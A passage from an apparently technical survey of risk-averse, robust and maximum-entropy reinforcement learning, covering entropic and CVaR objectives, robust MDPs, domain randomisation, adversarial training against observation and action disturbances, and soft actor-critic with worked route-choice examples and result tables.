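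Their method has the network predict x = log Z and compares it with a target y, also a logarithm. The gradient of the squared error between eˣ and eʸ contains the factor

eˣ(eˣ − eʸ) = exp(x + max(x, y)) × f(x, y),

where f always lies between −1 and 1. Only the exponential can become too large or too small. The method subtracts a constant from its exponent, chosen separately for each batch of data, and clips the result to between −5 and 5. As a result, the exponential factor for one sample can be at most about 150 times that for another in the same batch. With these changes, all four values of β led to optimal policies. The cost is that clipping limits the influence of the most extreme outcomes, so the critic no longer learns the exact entropic value.

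Granados and Pacheco then used the critic in an actor-critic method and tested it on three simulated robots that received noisy rewards in one region. The agent mostly avoided that region, and its average return was comparable to those of other risk-averse methods. But they report only mean returns and the share of time spent in the noisy region, not tail returns, and the comparison has no risk-neutral agent. Luo and Delage left out two of these robots, the ant and the half-cheetah, because agents can earn high returns there while wandering near the starting point. Time spent outside the noisy region is therefore weak evidence of caution.

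### Replacing the exponential with a learned model

Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expectation*, avoid the exponential altogether. Their critic learns a model q of the next state and uses the target

βr + γ(E_q[V(s′)] + log q(s′ | s)),

where V is β times the entropic value. This comes from a standard lower bound on the logarithm of an average exponential. Because β stays fixed at every step despite the discounting, the method aims at a nested version of the entropic objective.

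The paper's own analysis implies that the original risk adjustment disappears when the model is accurate. The critic then performs ordinary temporal-difference learning with the reward βr − γH, where H is the entropy (unpredictability) of the next state. The method divides the critic's values by β before comparing policies, which turns this reward into r − γH/β. With β = −0.01, that equals r + 100γH, so an agent meant to be cautious gets a large bonus for unpredictability.

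Some of the experiments fit this reading. In a grid with a cliff, where only the agent's own choices are random, paths averaged 17.0 steps with β = −0.01 and varied between runs. With β = 0.01, they averaged 15.0 steps and did not vary. In Mountain Car, where the agent has to find a distant goal, only the agents with negative β succeeded. Unpredictable behaviour could have helped them find the goal, but their success would be surprising if they were avoiding risk.

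The power-grid experiment is more favourable, and it compares average and tail performance:

| Agent | Total reward over 200 steps | Average of worst 5% of steps | Steps with an overloaded line |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = −0.01 | −182.5 | −3.11 | 54% |
| β = 0 | −169.6 | −4.05 | 61% |
| β = 0.01 | −242.2 | −5.07 | 64% |
| Distributional critic, Wang transform | −491.6 | −7.49 | 57% |

The agent with β = −0.01 earned about 8% less total reward than the neutral agent but improved the average of the worst steps by 23%. This tail measure covers individual steps, not whole episodes, so an agent could improve it and still have more disastrous episodes if its losses came close together.

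Jonnalagadda and colleagues also trained agents to manage a share portfolio and tested them on data from 2021 to 2023. The agent with their selected setting, β = −0.01, gained 22%, with a maximum drawdown (fall from a previous peak) of 23%. A distributional agent trained on CVaR gained 47% with a drawdown of 19%. The neutral agent lost 90%, largely because nothing limited its borrowing and its positions reached almost nine times its capital. Some of the reported figures conflict. The agent with β = −0.1 supposedly gained 46% with a Sharpe ratio (average return divided by volatility) of −0.86, but a portfolio that gains overall cannot have a negative ratio when the risk-free rate is zero.

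Their rule for choosing β is useful with any entropic method. The designer trains a neutral agent, measures the mean μ and variance σ² of its returns, and sets

β = ρ|μ|/σ²,

with ρ between −1 and 0 for a cautious agent. For the risky route, ρ = −0.5 gives β ≈ −0.1. If the rewards are all ten times as large, the rule automatically makes β ten times smaller.

### Setting a limit on tail risk

A designer who wants the highest mean return within a limit on tail risk can maximise E[G] subject to CVaR_α(G) ≥ L. *Policy Gradients for CVaR-Constrained MDPs* (2014) estimates CVaR from sampled episodes and uses policy gradients for both the objective and the constraint. A typical update adds λ times the CVaR gradient to the gradient of E[G]. The multiplier λ rises while CVaR is below L and falls towards zero while it is above.

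An agent can meet such a limit and still take the risky route often. Suppose the designer requires a CVaR at 10% of at least 1. The agent can meet this limit exactly by taking the safe and risky routes half the time each, with a mean return of 8.25. Each trip on the risky route still carries a 5% risk of an accident. Training may also have difficulty finding this mixture, because no fixed λ makes it the best policy. Always taking the risky route is best when λ is below about 0.038, and always taking the safe one is best when λ is higher, so the policy may swing between the two as λ changes.

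The limit can instead apply to a separate cost, such as damage to a robot. High rewards elsewhere then cannot compensate for the damage.

### When caution prevents learning

Risk aversion can stop an agent from discovering a policy that would be safe. A robot learning to walk falls often at first, so standing still has a better CVaR than walking, even if the robot would rarely fall once trained. One remedy is to start training with a risk-neutral objective, as CeSoR does.

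Another approach is optimistic exploration, which researchers applied in 2025 to risk-averse training with constraints. It uses one policy to collect data and trains a second for later use. Where estimates are uncertain, the first policy acts as if rewards will be high and costs low, so it tries actions that a cautious agent would avoid. The second policy learns from the results but keeps its risk-averse objective. The method is best suited to a simulator, since the first policy may have many accidents.

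### Checking the result

Measuring the tail of the return distribution takes far more data than measuring the mean. In 100 trips on the risky route, the number of accidents typically ranges from about three to seven, so the estimate of CVaR at 10% ranges from about 1 to −11. With 20 trips, the number of test episodes that Granados and Pacheco used per evaluation, there is a 36% chance of seeing no accidents, which would give an estimate of 10. With 10,000 trips, the typical error falls to about 0.65. Even 10,000 trips may be too few for very rare disasters, since after 3,000 episodes without an accident, we can conclude only that the accident rate is probably below 0.1%.

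The test episodes should be new, come from the normal environment without extra bad conditions, and be separate from the episodes used to choose the final policy. If a designer saves 25 versions of a policy during training and picks the one with the best estimated CVaR, that estimate is probably too high, because choosing the best estimate favors versions that got lucky. The test should use actual returns from complete episodes rather than the critic's predictions, which may have missed the accident.

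The designer should report the mean alongside the tail measure and compare both with those of a risk-neutral agent, trained by the same method on the same amount of data with α = 1 or β = 0. In the driving test, this comparison showed that the standard CVaR method had failed at its own objective. The risk-neutral agent must also be competent. In the portfolio test it lost 90% of its money, so outperforming it is weak evidence that risk aversion helped. A fairer comparison would have limited borrowing for every agent.

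## Training for changed environments and disturbed inputs

Risk-averse training protects an agent from accidents that happen in its simulator, at their simulated rate. Robust training is for cases where the simulator is wrong, for example about the accident rate or a robot's weight or sensor readings.

### The worst environment in a set

A robust Markov decision process has the usual states, actions and rewards, but it replaces the single table of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set U of possible tables. *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), which also allows uncertain rewards, defines a policy's robust performance as its expected return in the worst member of the set. The goal is therefore

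max over π of min over P in U of E[G | π, P].

The two routes are equally good at an accident rate of 1/15 (about 6.7%), so a robust agent takes the safe route if the set contains any higher rate. The lowest rate in the set and the likelihood of each rate don't affect its choice.

For tasks with several steps, the worst-case Bellman equation is

Q(s, a) = min over P in U(s, a) of E[r + γ max Q(s′, a′)],

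where U(s, a) contains the possible probabilities of what follows action a in state s. One can think of the minimum as the move of an adversary, who picks the worst probabilities after the agent has picked its action. Suppose the toll gate from the earlier example leads to both routes. With accident rates of up to 10%, the adversary lowers the risky route to 7, the agent takes the safe route, and the gate is worth −1 + 0.9 × 8 = 6.2, compared with 6.65 at a known rate of 5%.

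### Independent choices in every state

The equation is correct only if the adversary's choice of probabilities for one state and action never restricts its choices for others. Researchers call a set of allowed probabilities with this property sa-rectangular. The worst case for an action then depends only on the values of the next states, so the calculation can proceed one state at a time. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that without any such structure, even approximating the worst-case value of one fixed policy is NP-hard. According to *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025), sets without this structure have no Bellman update that is a contraction, so the usual argument for convergence fails.

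Independence can make the adversary unrealistically strong. Suppose the risky route has two stretches, one with an accident rate of 5% and the other with none, but nobody knows which is which. The overall rate is 5% either way, and the mean is 8.5. A rectangular set lets both stretches be dangerous at once, which raises the overall rate to 9.75% and lowers the mean to about 7.1. The agent then takes the safe route, even though the two stretches cannot both be dangerous.

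A weaker condition, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but lets the designer link the actions within each state. The difference appears in this simplified version of an example from Grand-Clément's *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026). An agent has two actions. The first leads to a good state, worth 1, with probability p and otherwise to a bad state, worth 0. The second has the same probabilities swapped. If an adversary can choose any p from 0 to 1 separately for each action, it can make both lead to the bad state, so every policy is worth 0. If the same p applies to both actions, an agent that chooses between them by tossing a fair coin reaches the good state half the time whatever p is, while an agent that always picks the same action may still get 0. The best robust policy can therefore be random, whereas an ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic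 optimal policy. Grand-Clément points out that random choices are hard to justify to practitioners in settings such as healthcare.

Rigter describes other ways to restrain the adversary. One limits how many times the probabilities may deviate from their nominal values. Another lists complete candidate environments, which keeps the errors in different states consistent but means the problem cannot be solved one state at a time. A third changes the goal to minimax regret, which compares a policy in each environment with the best policy for that environment and minimises the largest shortfall. If the accident rate may be anything from 0 to 10%, the safe route can fall short by 2 and the risky route by 1, so an agent that must commit to one route would take the risky one, although its worst-case mean is lower.

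### When risk aversion gives robustness

CVaR, the average of the worst fraction α of returns, is also the lowest mean return an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α, as long as the probabilities still add up to 1. For CVaR at 10%, the largest allowed factor is ten. On the risky route, the adversary's worst choice is to raise the accident rate from 0.05 to 0.5, which leaves 0.5 for a good trip. The mean is then 0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 10 = −5, the CVaR calculated earlier.

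Han, He and Liu (2026) note in *Robust Bayesian Dynamic Programming for On-policy Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* that other coherent risk measures can also be written as worst-case means, each with its own uncertainty set. The entropic objective is not coherent, but it has a softer version of this form, in which the adversary may choose any probabilities but incurs a penalty for moving away from the original ones. At β = −0.1, the adversary raises the accident rate to about 51%, which gives a mean of −5.4. Adding the penalty of 8.7 gives the same 3.30 as before.

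For tasks with several steps, *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making* (Chow, Tamar and colleagues, 2015) proves that the CVaR of the whole return equals the lowest mean return that an adversary with a limited budget can cause. The adversary may multiply the probability of each transition by some factor, but the product of the factors along any trajectory must not exceed 1/α. Suppose the return is the sum of two fair coins that each give 0 or 1, and α = 0.5, so the budget is 2. The adversary makes the first coin give 0 with probability 3/4 instead of 1/2, a factor of 1.5. If the first coin gives 0, a factor of 4/3 remains, so the second coin gives 0 with probability 2/3. If the first coin gives 1, the adversary has enough budget left to make the second coin certain to give 0. The mean total is 0.5, which equals the static CVaR.

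If the adversary could use a factor of 2 at every step, both coins would always give 0. The resulting value is the nested value, and the corresponding uncertainty set is rectangular. Nested measures and rectangular sets are both so cautious because they allow the worst to happen at every step.

The equivalence has two practical limits. First, it applies to the value of a given policy and does not show how to find the best one. Chow and colleagues also proposed a planning algorithm in 2015, but Hau and colleagues and Godbout and Durand later showed that it was flawed. Second, the adversary can only rescale the probabilities of events that already occur in the simulator. If a simulated robot always has the same weight, a heavier robot has probability zero, and rescaling leaves it at zero. CVaR training in a nearly deterministic simulator therefore gives little protection if the simulated weight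 is wrong.

Han and colleagues recommend modelling chance separately from errors in the model, although the two can be combined. Suppose the accident rate is either 0 or 10%, with equal probability. Combining the two cases gives an overall rate of 5% and a CVaR of −5 at the 10% level. Calculating CVaR separately for each case and taking the worse result gives a score of −20. An agent that is robust but not risk-averse compares the two means, 10 and 7, and scores the route at 7. The score of −20 suits a designer who wants protection from accidents even if the true rate is 10%.

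### Training across many simulators

Domain randomisation, the simplest practical method, draws the simulator's parameters at random for each episode and trains the policy as usual. This maximises the average return over environments, not the return in the worst one. If the accident rate is 2% or 10% with equal probability, the risky route's average return is 8.2, so the agent takes it even though its mean return is only 7 when the rate is 10%.

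EPOpt (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) covers the range between average-case and worst-case training. For each update, it draws 240 simulators, runs one episode in each, and updates the policy only on the fraction ε of episodes with the lowest returns. With ε = 1, this is domain randomisation. With smaller values, as with the CVaR policy gradient, the agent may never learn from its successes. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore used ε = 1 for the first 100 of 200 updates.

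They trained a simulated one-legged robot, the hopper, with a torso mass between 3 and 9 and varying friction, joint damping and inertia. They then tested each policy across a grid of parameter values:

| Training | Mean return | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average parameters | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| ε = 1 (domain randomisation) | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
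| ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Randomisation alone nearly doubled the mean. Training on the worst tenth of episodes reduced the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile, which is a good trade-off for most purposes. Halving ε then lowered both the mean and the 10th percentile and barely improved the 5th percentile.

Because EPOpt runs only one episode per simulator, it cannot distinguish a difficult environment from bad luck. This matters little for the hopper, where most of the variation comes from the parameters. On the risky route, where the accident rate ranges from 4% to 6% across simulators, about half of the worst tenth of episodes would be accidents. That tenth would have an average return of about −5, so EPOpt would choose the safe route, even though the risky route's mean return is 8.2 in the worst simulator.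 A designer who wants robustness without risk aversion has to run many episodes in each simulator and rank the simulators by average return. Here that would take hundreds of trips per simulator, because the means range only from 8.2 to 8.8 while the returns of single trips have a standard deviation of 6.5.

### Training against a learned adversary

EPOpt requires a list of the parameters that might be wrong. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) avoids this by treating modelling errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, acts like a force against the direction of motion. A second agent, the adversary, learns where and when to push the robot. Both agents observe the state and act at every step, and the adversary's reward is the negative of the first agent's. Training alternates between the two agents, keeping one fixed while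 the other improves.

The adversary found some effective strategies. For example, when the cart was moving fast with its pole upright, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. Pushing the other way would have been less effective because the cart could have slowed down.

Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task with this method and 50 without an adversary. Adversarial training gave a higher average return on all four harder tasks when tested without disturbances. The best single policies were closer in return. Adversarial training scored 5,444 against 5,093 on HalfCheetah and 5,854 against 5,418 on Walker2d, but slightly less than ordinary training on Hopper and Swimmer. Policies trained with an adversary also coped better with changes in mass and friction, which is more convincing evidence of robustness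 because both had stayed fixed during training.

Alternating training can be unstable, as the example with two linked actions shows. If the agent favours the first action, the adversary sets p to 0. The agent then switches to the second action, the adversary sets p to 1, and this can continue indefinitely. The best policy is to toss a coin, but neither side reaches it by responding to the other's latest move. Keeping the adversary fixed would stop the cycle, but Pinto and colleagues warn that the agent may then learn to beat only that adversary. They also found that very large forces made learning unstable.

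### Disturbed observations

An adversary can also alter what the agent sees without changing the environment. In a state-adversarial Markov decision process, the agent chooses its action from a false reading s̃ close to the true state s, but the environment still transitions from s. In a typical test, each reading may be off by up to 0.15.

For a fixed policy, finding the worst readings is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker observes the true state, outputs a false reading as its action, and receives the negative of the agent's reward. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) alternates between training such an attacker and training the agent, a method called ATLA. The attacker has to choose a reading for every sensor, which is hard when there are many. A later variant, PA-ATLA, instead learns which action would hurt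 the agent most, then calculates a reading that makes the agent take it.

Smoothness regularisers do not need an attacker. They add a penalty to the training loss,

κ × max over s̃ near s of D(π(·|s), π(·|s̃)),

where D measures the difference between two sets of action probabilities and κ sets the weight. A policy that takes the risky route with probability 0.9 at a sensor reading of 0.50 and with probability 0.2 at 0.51 pays a large penalty. The basic version penalises such a change equally whether the other action is harmless or disastrous. WocaR, another method, trains an extra critic to predict worst-case returns and makes the penalty larger in states where a wrong action would be costly.

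Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, introduced Advis, which estimates worst-case returns from ordinary training episodes. It calculates how far false readings could shift the policy's output, and so how unlikely each good action could become, then uses this to reweight the episodes. If an attack could halve the probability of each of three good actions in a row, their combined weight falls to one eighth. Over long episodes these weights become tiny or huge, so Advis uses short stretches of each episode and increases the attack strength gradually.

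Andam and colleagues compared six methods on three simulated robots. Each cell below gives the return without an attack, then the return under the strongest attack they found. Radial trains PPO on a worst-case bound of its usual loss.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| Radial | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
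| ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 |
| WocaR | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 |

Advis performed best under attack on every robot, but its ordinary return on Hopper and Walker2d was about a quarter lower than the smoothness penalty's. The penalty is simpler than both alternating methods and beat them under attack on two of the three robots. It took about 1.9 times as long to train as plain PPO, compared with 3.9 times for PA-ATLA and 1.4 times for Advis with a similar batch size. All the figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Andam and colleagues tuned each method's settings against the same attackers they used in the final comparison.

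### Disturbed actions

A motor may also fail to carry out the chosen action exactly. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, describe two earlier formulations of this problem. In one, the adversary's action replaces the agent's with a fixed probability. In the other, the robot carries out a blend of the two actions. Nie and colleagues instead add an error δ of at most ε to each component of the action, and train a critic on the worst case:

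Q(s, a) = r + γ E[min over |δ| ≤ ε of E[Q(s′, a′ + δ)]].

This update is provably a contraction for a fixed policy. In practice, gradient descent on the critic finds a harmful δ, so the method doesn't need a second agent or extra episodes.

The method also keeps an ordinary critic alongside the worst-case critic, and the policy learns from both. Near a ledge, for example, the ordinary critic may assign a higher value to the shortest path along the edge, while the worst-case critic may assign a higher value to keeping a distance. When the two gradients conflict, the method removes from each the component that opposes the other, then combines what is left. An entropy term, the subject of the next section, can also give a policy some robustness.

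### The cost in ordinary return

In *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization*, Li, Lv and colleagues (2025) measured how much ordinary return an agent loses when it trains against the strongest attack on its observations. They trained 17 agents per method and reported the median agent. The table again gives the return without an attack, followed by the lowest return under six kinds of attack.

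| Task | Ordinary PPO | Strongest-attack training | Smoothness penalty | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,518 / 1,286 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,367 / 2,355 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

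Training against the strongest attack reduced ordinary returns by 32% to 72%. The smoothness penalty reduced them by at most about 5% and produced more robust agents on three of the four tasks, so robustness does not necessarily require a large loss in ordinary returns.

Li and colleagues attribute the loss to the training process. If false readings never change which action is best, a policy that takes the best action on every reading, true or false, is optimal with or without an attack. But a full-strength attacker sharply lowers the score of every vulnerable policy, including those between a poor robust policy and a good one. Gradient updates then stop at the poor policy because every small change lowers the score. In a two-state problem, about a third of the starting policies ended up at such a poor policy. In the robot tasks, some false readings may well change the best action, so part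 of the loss could be a genuine trade-off.

The proposed remedy, BARPO, uses an attacker that tries to change the policy's action probabilities as much as possible rather than to minimise its return. This change alone raised ordinary returns by 75% to 156% compared with strongest-attack training. BAR-PPO, the version in the table, also includes ordinary PPO training. It recovered most of the lost return and had the best worst-case score on all four tasks.

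Those worst-case scores depend on how thoroughly the testers searched for attacks. On HalfCheetah, WocaR scored 2,270 under the worst attack in Li and colleagues' experiments, but −89 in Andam and colleagues' experiments. Andam and colleagues tested many more attackers and removed a smoothness penalty that earlier studies had added to the method. BAR-PPO might also look less robust in a broader test.

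### How strong the disturbances should be

If the set of possible disturbances (the uncertainty set) is too wide, the agent may give up on the task. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, show this in a grid with a goal in one corner and cells that end the episode with a penalty. When the set is wide, exact worst-case planning produces an agent that stays away from the path to the goal.

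An attack can also make a task impossible. Schott and colleagues give the example of a narrow bridge. If the attacker corrupts the agent's observations on the bridge and there is no other way across, no policy can succeed, and the agent gets no useful feedback from training. If there is a slightly longer route, the agent learns to take it under the same attack. A single attack strength for the whole task can therefore be too weak in open areas and too strong on the bridge.

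Schott and colleagues adjust the attack strength in each state so that a chosen fraction of the possible return remains achievable. If the best policy can get 10 without an attack and 0 under the full attack, a fraction of 0.6 means that the attack must leave a return of at least 6 achievable. A critic that takes the attack strength as an input estimates how strong the attack can be. They tested this only on HalfCheetah and only with disturbed observations, using three training runs per setting. Agents trained at one fixed strength were robust mainly at that strength, while agents trained at random strengths were robust over a wider range. Training with adaptive attacks at a fraction of 0.6 led to higher returns than either method, both with and without an attack.

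However, if the full attack destroys all reward everywhere, limiting it this way leaves the ordinary best policy unchanged. The agent then learns to recover from disturbances on its usual path, but has no reason to choose a safer one.

Data from the real environment can shrink the uncertainty set. After 100 trips with five accidents, a 95% confidence interval for the accident rate runs from about 2% to 11%, and a robust agent takes the safe route. After 1,000 trips with 50 accidents, the interval runs from about 3.8% to 6.5%. The risky route's worst mean is then about 8.05, just high enough for the agent to prefer that route. Rajeswaran and colleagues did something similar with a hopper whose mass and friction were far from what the designer had assumed. They updated the distribution of simulators after every episode and got a good policy after 11 episodes, whereas ordinary training from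 scratch would have needed more than 20,000. The target was itself a simulator, and its mass and friction were among the parameters the method could adjust.

### Testing on new disturbances

A robustness test should include disturbances absent from training. For instance, Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a hopper policy with varying friction, damping and inertia but a fixed torso mass of 6, then tested it with other masses. The policy worked over a broad range of masses, though the range was wider when training also varied the mass. Plotting the return against the strength of the disturbance, from zero to well beyond the training level, is also useful because an agent trained at one strength can do badly at both weaker and stronger ones.

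Learned attackers have to be trained afresh against each final policy. Andam and colleagues tried 432 settings of one attack on six defences and found little overlap between the strongest 5% of settings for each defence. If testers tune an attack on one defence and reuse it on another, the second may look more robust than it is. Andam and colleagues therefore used 2,328 attackers per agent, compared with the 30 to 200 typical of earlier studies. This took about 8,300 processor-hours per environment for the six defences. Random search takes less computation. In a smaller test, trying up to 56 randomly chosen settings came close to the strongest attack from the full search but never matched it.

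The average return over all attackers can hide a serious weakness. In one comparison of five agents, both the mean and the median favoured an agent that failed catastrophically against some attackers. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the minimum or the CVaR, which here is the average return over the most damaging fraction of attackers, not over the worst episodes. Testers should choose this fraction before seeing the results, because it can change the ranking. On Walker2d, for example, Advis did better than the smoothness penalty against the worst 2% of attackers but worse against larger fractions.

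In the hopper experiment, domain randomisation alone produced the whole gain in mean return over training on a single simulator. A worst-case method should therefore have to beat domain randomisation on the tail measure, and evaluations should report the mean return of both.

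## Adding entropy to the objective

An agent that maximises expected return has no reason to act randomly once it has found the best action. The maximum-entropy objective adds a reward for randomness in the agent's choice of actions. This randomness can help the agent explore during training, and a policy that includes several ways of doing a task may work better when conditions change.

### From entropy to a softmax policy

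The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s),

summed over the actions. It is 0 if the policy always takes the same action, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if it tosses a fair coin between two. The maximum-entropy objective adds this amount at every step, weighted by a temperature α (unrelated to the CVaR level of earlier sections):

E[Σ γᵗ (rₜ + αH(π(·|sₜ)))].

Suppose the agent knows only the safe and risky routes, and takes the risky one with probability p. It then maximises

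8.5p + 8(1 − p) − α[p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p)].

Setting the derivative to zero gives log(p/(1 − p)) = 0.5/α. With any number of actions, the same calculation gives the softmax policy, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α). At α = 1 the agent takes the risky route about 62% of the time and averages 8.31. At α = 0.1 it takes that route about 99% of the time and averages almost 8.5. Multiplying all rewards by ten has the same effect on the policy as dividing the temperature by ten.

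The entropy term measures the randomness of the agent's actions, not of their outcomes. At α = 1 the agent has an accident on 3.1% of trips instead of 5%, but only because the safe route's mean is close to the risky one's. It would choose a route with a mean of 8 and far worse accidents just as often as the safe one.

When a task has several steps, the value of a state includes the entropy the agent will collect later:

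V(s) = E[Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s)], with Q(s, a) = r + γE[V(s′)].

For a fixed policy, this update is a contraction (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). At α = 1, the choice between the two routes has a soft value of 8.97, of which 8.31 is return and 0.66 is entropy. The toll gate from the earlier example therefore has a soft value of −1 + 0.9 × 8.97 = 7.08, although the agent's average return from there is 6.48.

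### Soft actor-critic

The best-known method of this kind is soft actor-critic (SAC), which Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, designed for continuous actions. It stores every transition and trains on random samples from the store, whereas PPO needs fresh data for each round of updates. In its now usual form, SAC repeats three steps:

1. The actor takes an action, and the agent stores the result.
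2. For each sampled transition, the actor proposes an action a′ in the next state. Two critics then learn the target r + γ[min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a′|s′)], where slowly updated copies of the critics supply Q₁ and Q₂.
3. The actor's parameters move in the direction that increases min(Q₁, Q₂) − α log π(a|s) for its own actions.

The last step pulls the policy towards the softmax, but the actor usually outputs only the mean and width of a bell curve. *MePoly* (2026) points out that this limits which distributions the policy can represent. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the softmax has two peaks, but a single bell curve must either cover only one peak or put probability on steering into the obstacle.

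Across five runs per task, SAC roughly matched other methods on easy simulated robots and clearly beat them on hard ones, such as a humanoid with 21 action dimensions. A variant with a deterministic actor and no entropy term gave much more erratic results on the humanoid. For evaluation, Haarnoja and colleagues used the mean of the bell curve instead of a random action, which generally raised the return. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, find this practice troubling because it suggests that nobody actually wants to optimise the random policy. The practice makes sense if the entropy term is there to help training.

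### Tuning the temperature automatically

A fixed temperature needs retuning for every task because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. A follow-up paper, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), lets the designer set a target entropy instead. The temperature rises while the policy's entropy is below the target and falls while it is above it. The usual target is −1 per action dimension, which is possible because the entropy of a continuous distribution can be negative. If actions range from −1 to 1, this is the entropy of a uniform distribution over about 18% of the range.

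In theory, the entropy target in SAC with automatic temperature tuning is a minimum. Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, points out that the temperature adjusts in both directions, so in practice the entropy settles close to the target instead of being maximised. Kobayashi adds a learned, state-dependent margin above the minimum. In simulation, this mostly increased the entropy and made the policies more robust to adversarial attacks.

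An entropy target that is too high can make the agent act almost at random. Kobayashi cites a version of SAC for discrete actions that sets the target at 98% of the maximum entropy. An agent that met this target when choosing between the safe and risky routes would take the better one only 58% of the time, however much better it was.

### Part of the goal or an aid to training

SAC uses entropy in both the critic's target and the actor's update. *Do You Need the Entropy Reward (in Practice)?* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2022) calls the first an "entropy reward" and the second an "entropy cost". The entropy reward makes the agent seek out states where it can act randomly later. The entropy cost only keeps the policy from becoming deterministic too soon in the current state. Many implementations of PPO and similar methods use only the entropy cost.

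The two can lead to different decisions. Suppose the agent can accept a guaranteed 8.7 now or go on to choose between the safe and risky routes. With the entropy reward at α = 1, going on is worth 8.97, so the agent goes on. Without the entropy reward, going on is worth 8.31, so the agent accepts the 8.7.

The entropy reward is a particular problem when the agent can control how long an episode lasts. Yu and colleagues built a chain of five positions in which each step gives a reward of −0.05 until the agent reaches the right-hand end. Actions range from −1 to 1, and only values of at least 0.8 move the agent right. At a temperature of 0.2, random actions add an entropy reward of about 0.14 per step, so the agent gains a net 0.09 per step by staying in the chain and has no reason to finish. SAC made hardly any progress at this fixed temperature. It eventually succeeded with automatic temperature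 tuning, but more slowly than SACLite, a version without the entropy reward.

Similarly, a simulated walking robot did the splits at one stage of training and stayed there until the time limit, which let it collect entropy rewards without risking a fall. The behaviour persisted for some time after the tuned temperature had become very small.

Yu and colleagues then compared SAC and SACLite on a wide range of control tasks. They performed about equally on four standard running tasks. SACLite was much better at pushing a box and picking one up, and on three of eight tasks from another benchmark. Overall, the entropy cost accounted for most or all of the benefit, which makes SACLite the better default when only the task return matters.

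A random policy can also be useful in itself. Eysenbach and Levine give the example of a cookie hidden in one of two jars, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and an agent that must use the same policy on every attempt. If the agent always opens the likelier jar, it never finds the cookie in one case out of five. The policy that minimizes the average number of attempts chooses each jar in proportion to the square root of its probability, here two thirds and one third, and needs 1.8 attempts on average. A maximum-entropy agent finds this policy if its reward is half the logarithm of each jar's probability. An agent with a memory would need only 1.2 attempts on average, because it would try the other jar second.

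### The robustness proofs

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, show that the maximum-entropy objective also protects against some changes to the rewards and the environment. Their first result concerns rewards. Apart from a constant, the objective equals the worst expected return that an adversary can cause by replacing the reward r with another reward r̃. For a single choice at temperature 1, the adversary must keep

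log Σ exp(r − r̃) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over the actions and ε is its budget.

For the two routes, the smallest budget that allows the original values of 8.5 and 8 is log 2. If the agent always takes the risky route, the adversary can lower that route's value almost to 7.81 by making the safe route far more valuable. Against the softmax policy, the worst it can do is set both routes' values to 8.28. The softmax policy therefore has the better guarantee because it is random, just as a random player is hard to exploit at rock-paper-scissors.

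The second result covers changes in how the environment responds to actions. It requires positive rewards, and the agent must train on a transformed reward,

r̄ = (1/T) log r + H(s′|s, a),

where T is the number of steps and the last term is the entropy of the next state. That term is a constant if every state is equally noisy. Otherwise, computing it takes a model of the environment. If J is the maximum-entropy objective with reward r̄, the worst-case return is at least

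T × exp(J − ε),

where ε now limits how far the adversary may move the transition probabilities. (The inequality printed in the paper leaves out ε. With one step, two equally likely actions and a reward that is always 1, it would guarantee 2, which is impossible. The correction does not change which policy has the best bound.) Eysenbach and Levine also show that the budget in their construction is at least the policy's total entropy, so a more random policy goes with a larger set of disturbances.

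The bound can be very loose. Doubling the reward at every step adds only log 2 to J, the same amount as choosing between two actions with equal probability at a single step. Over 100 steps, an agent that followed the theorem literally would act almost at random, so the proof is little help in choosing a temperature for a long task.

### What the robustness experiments compared

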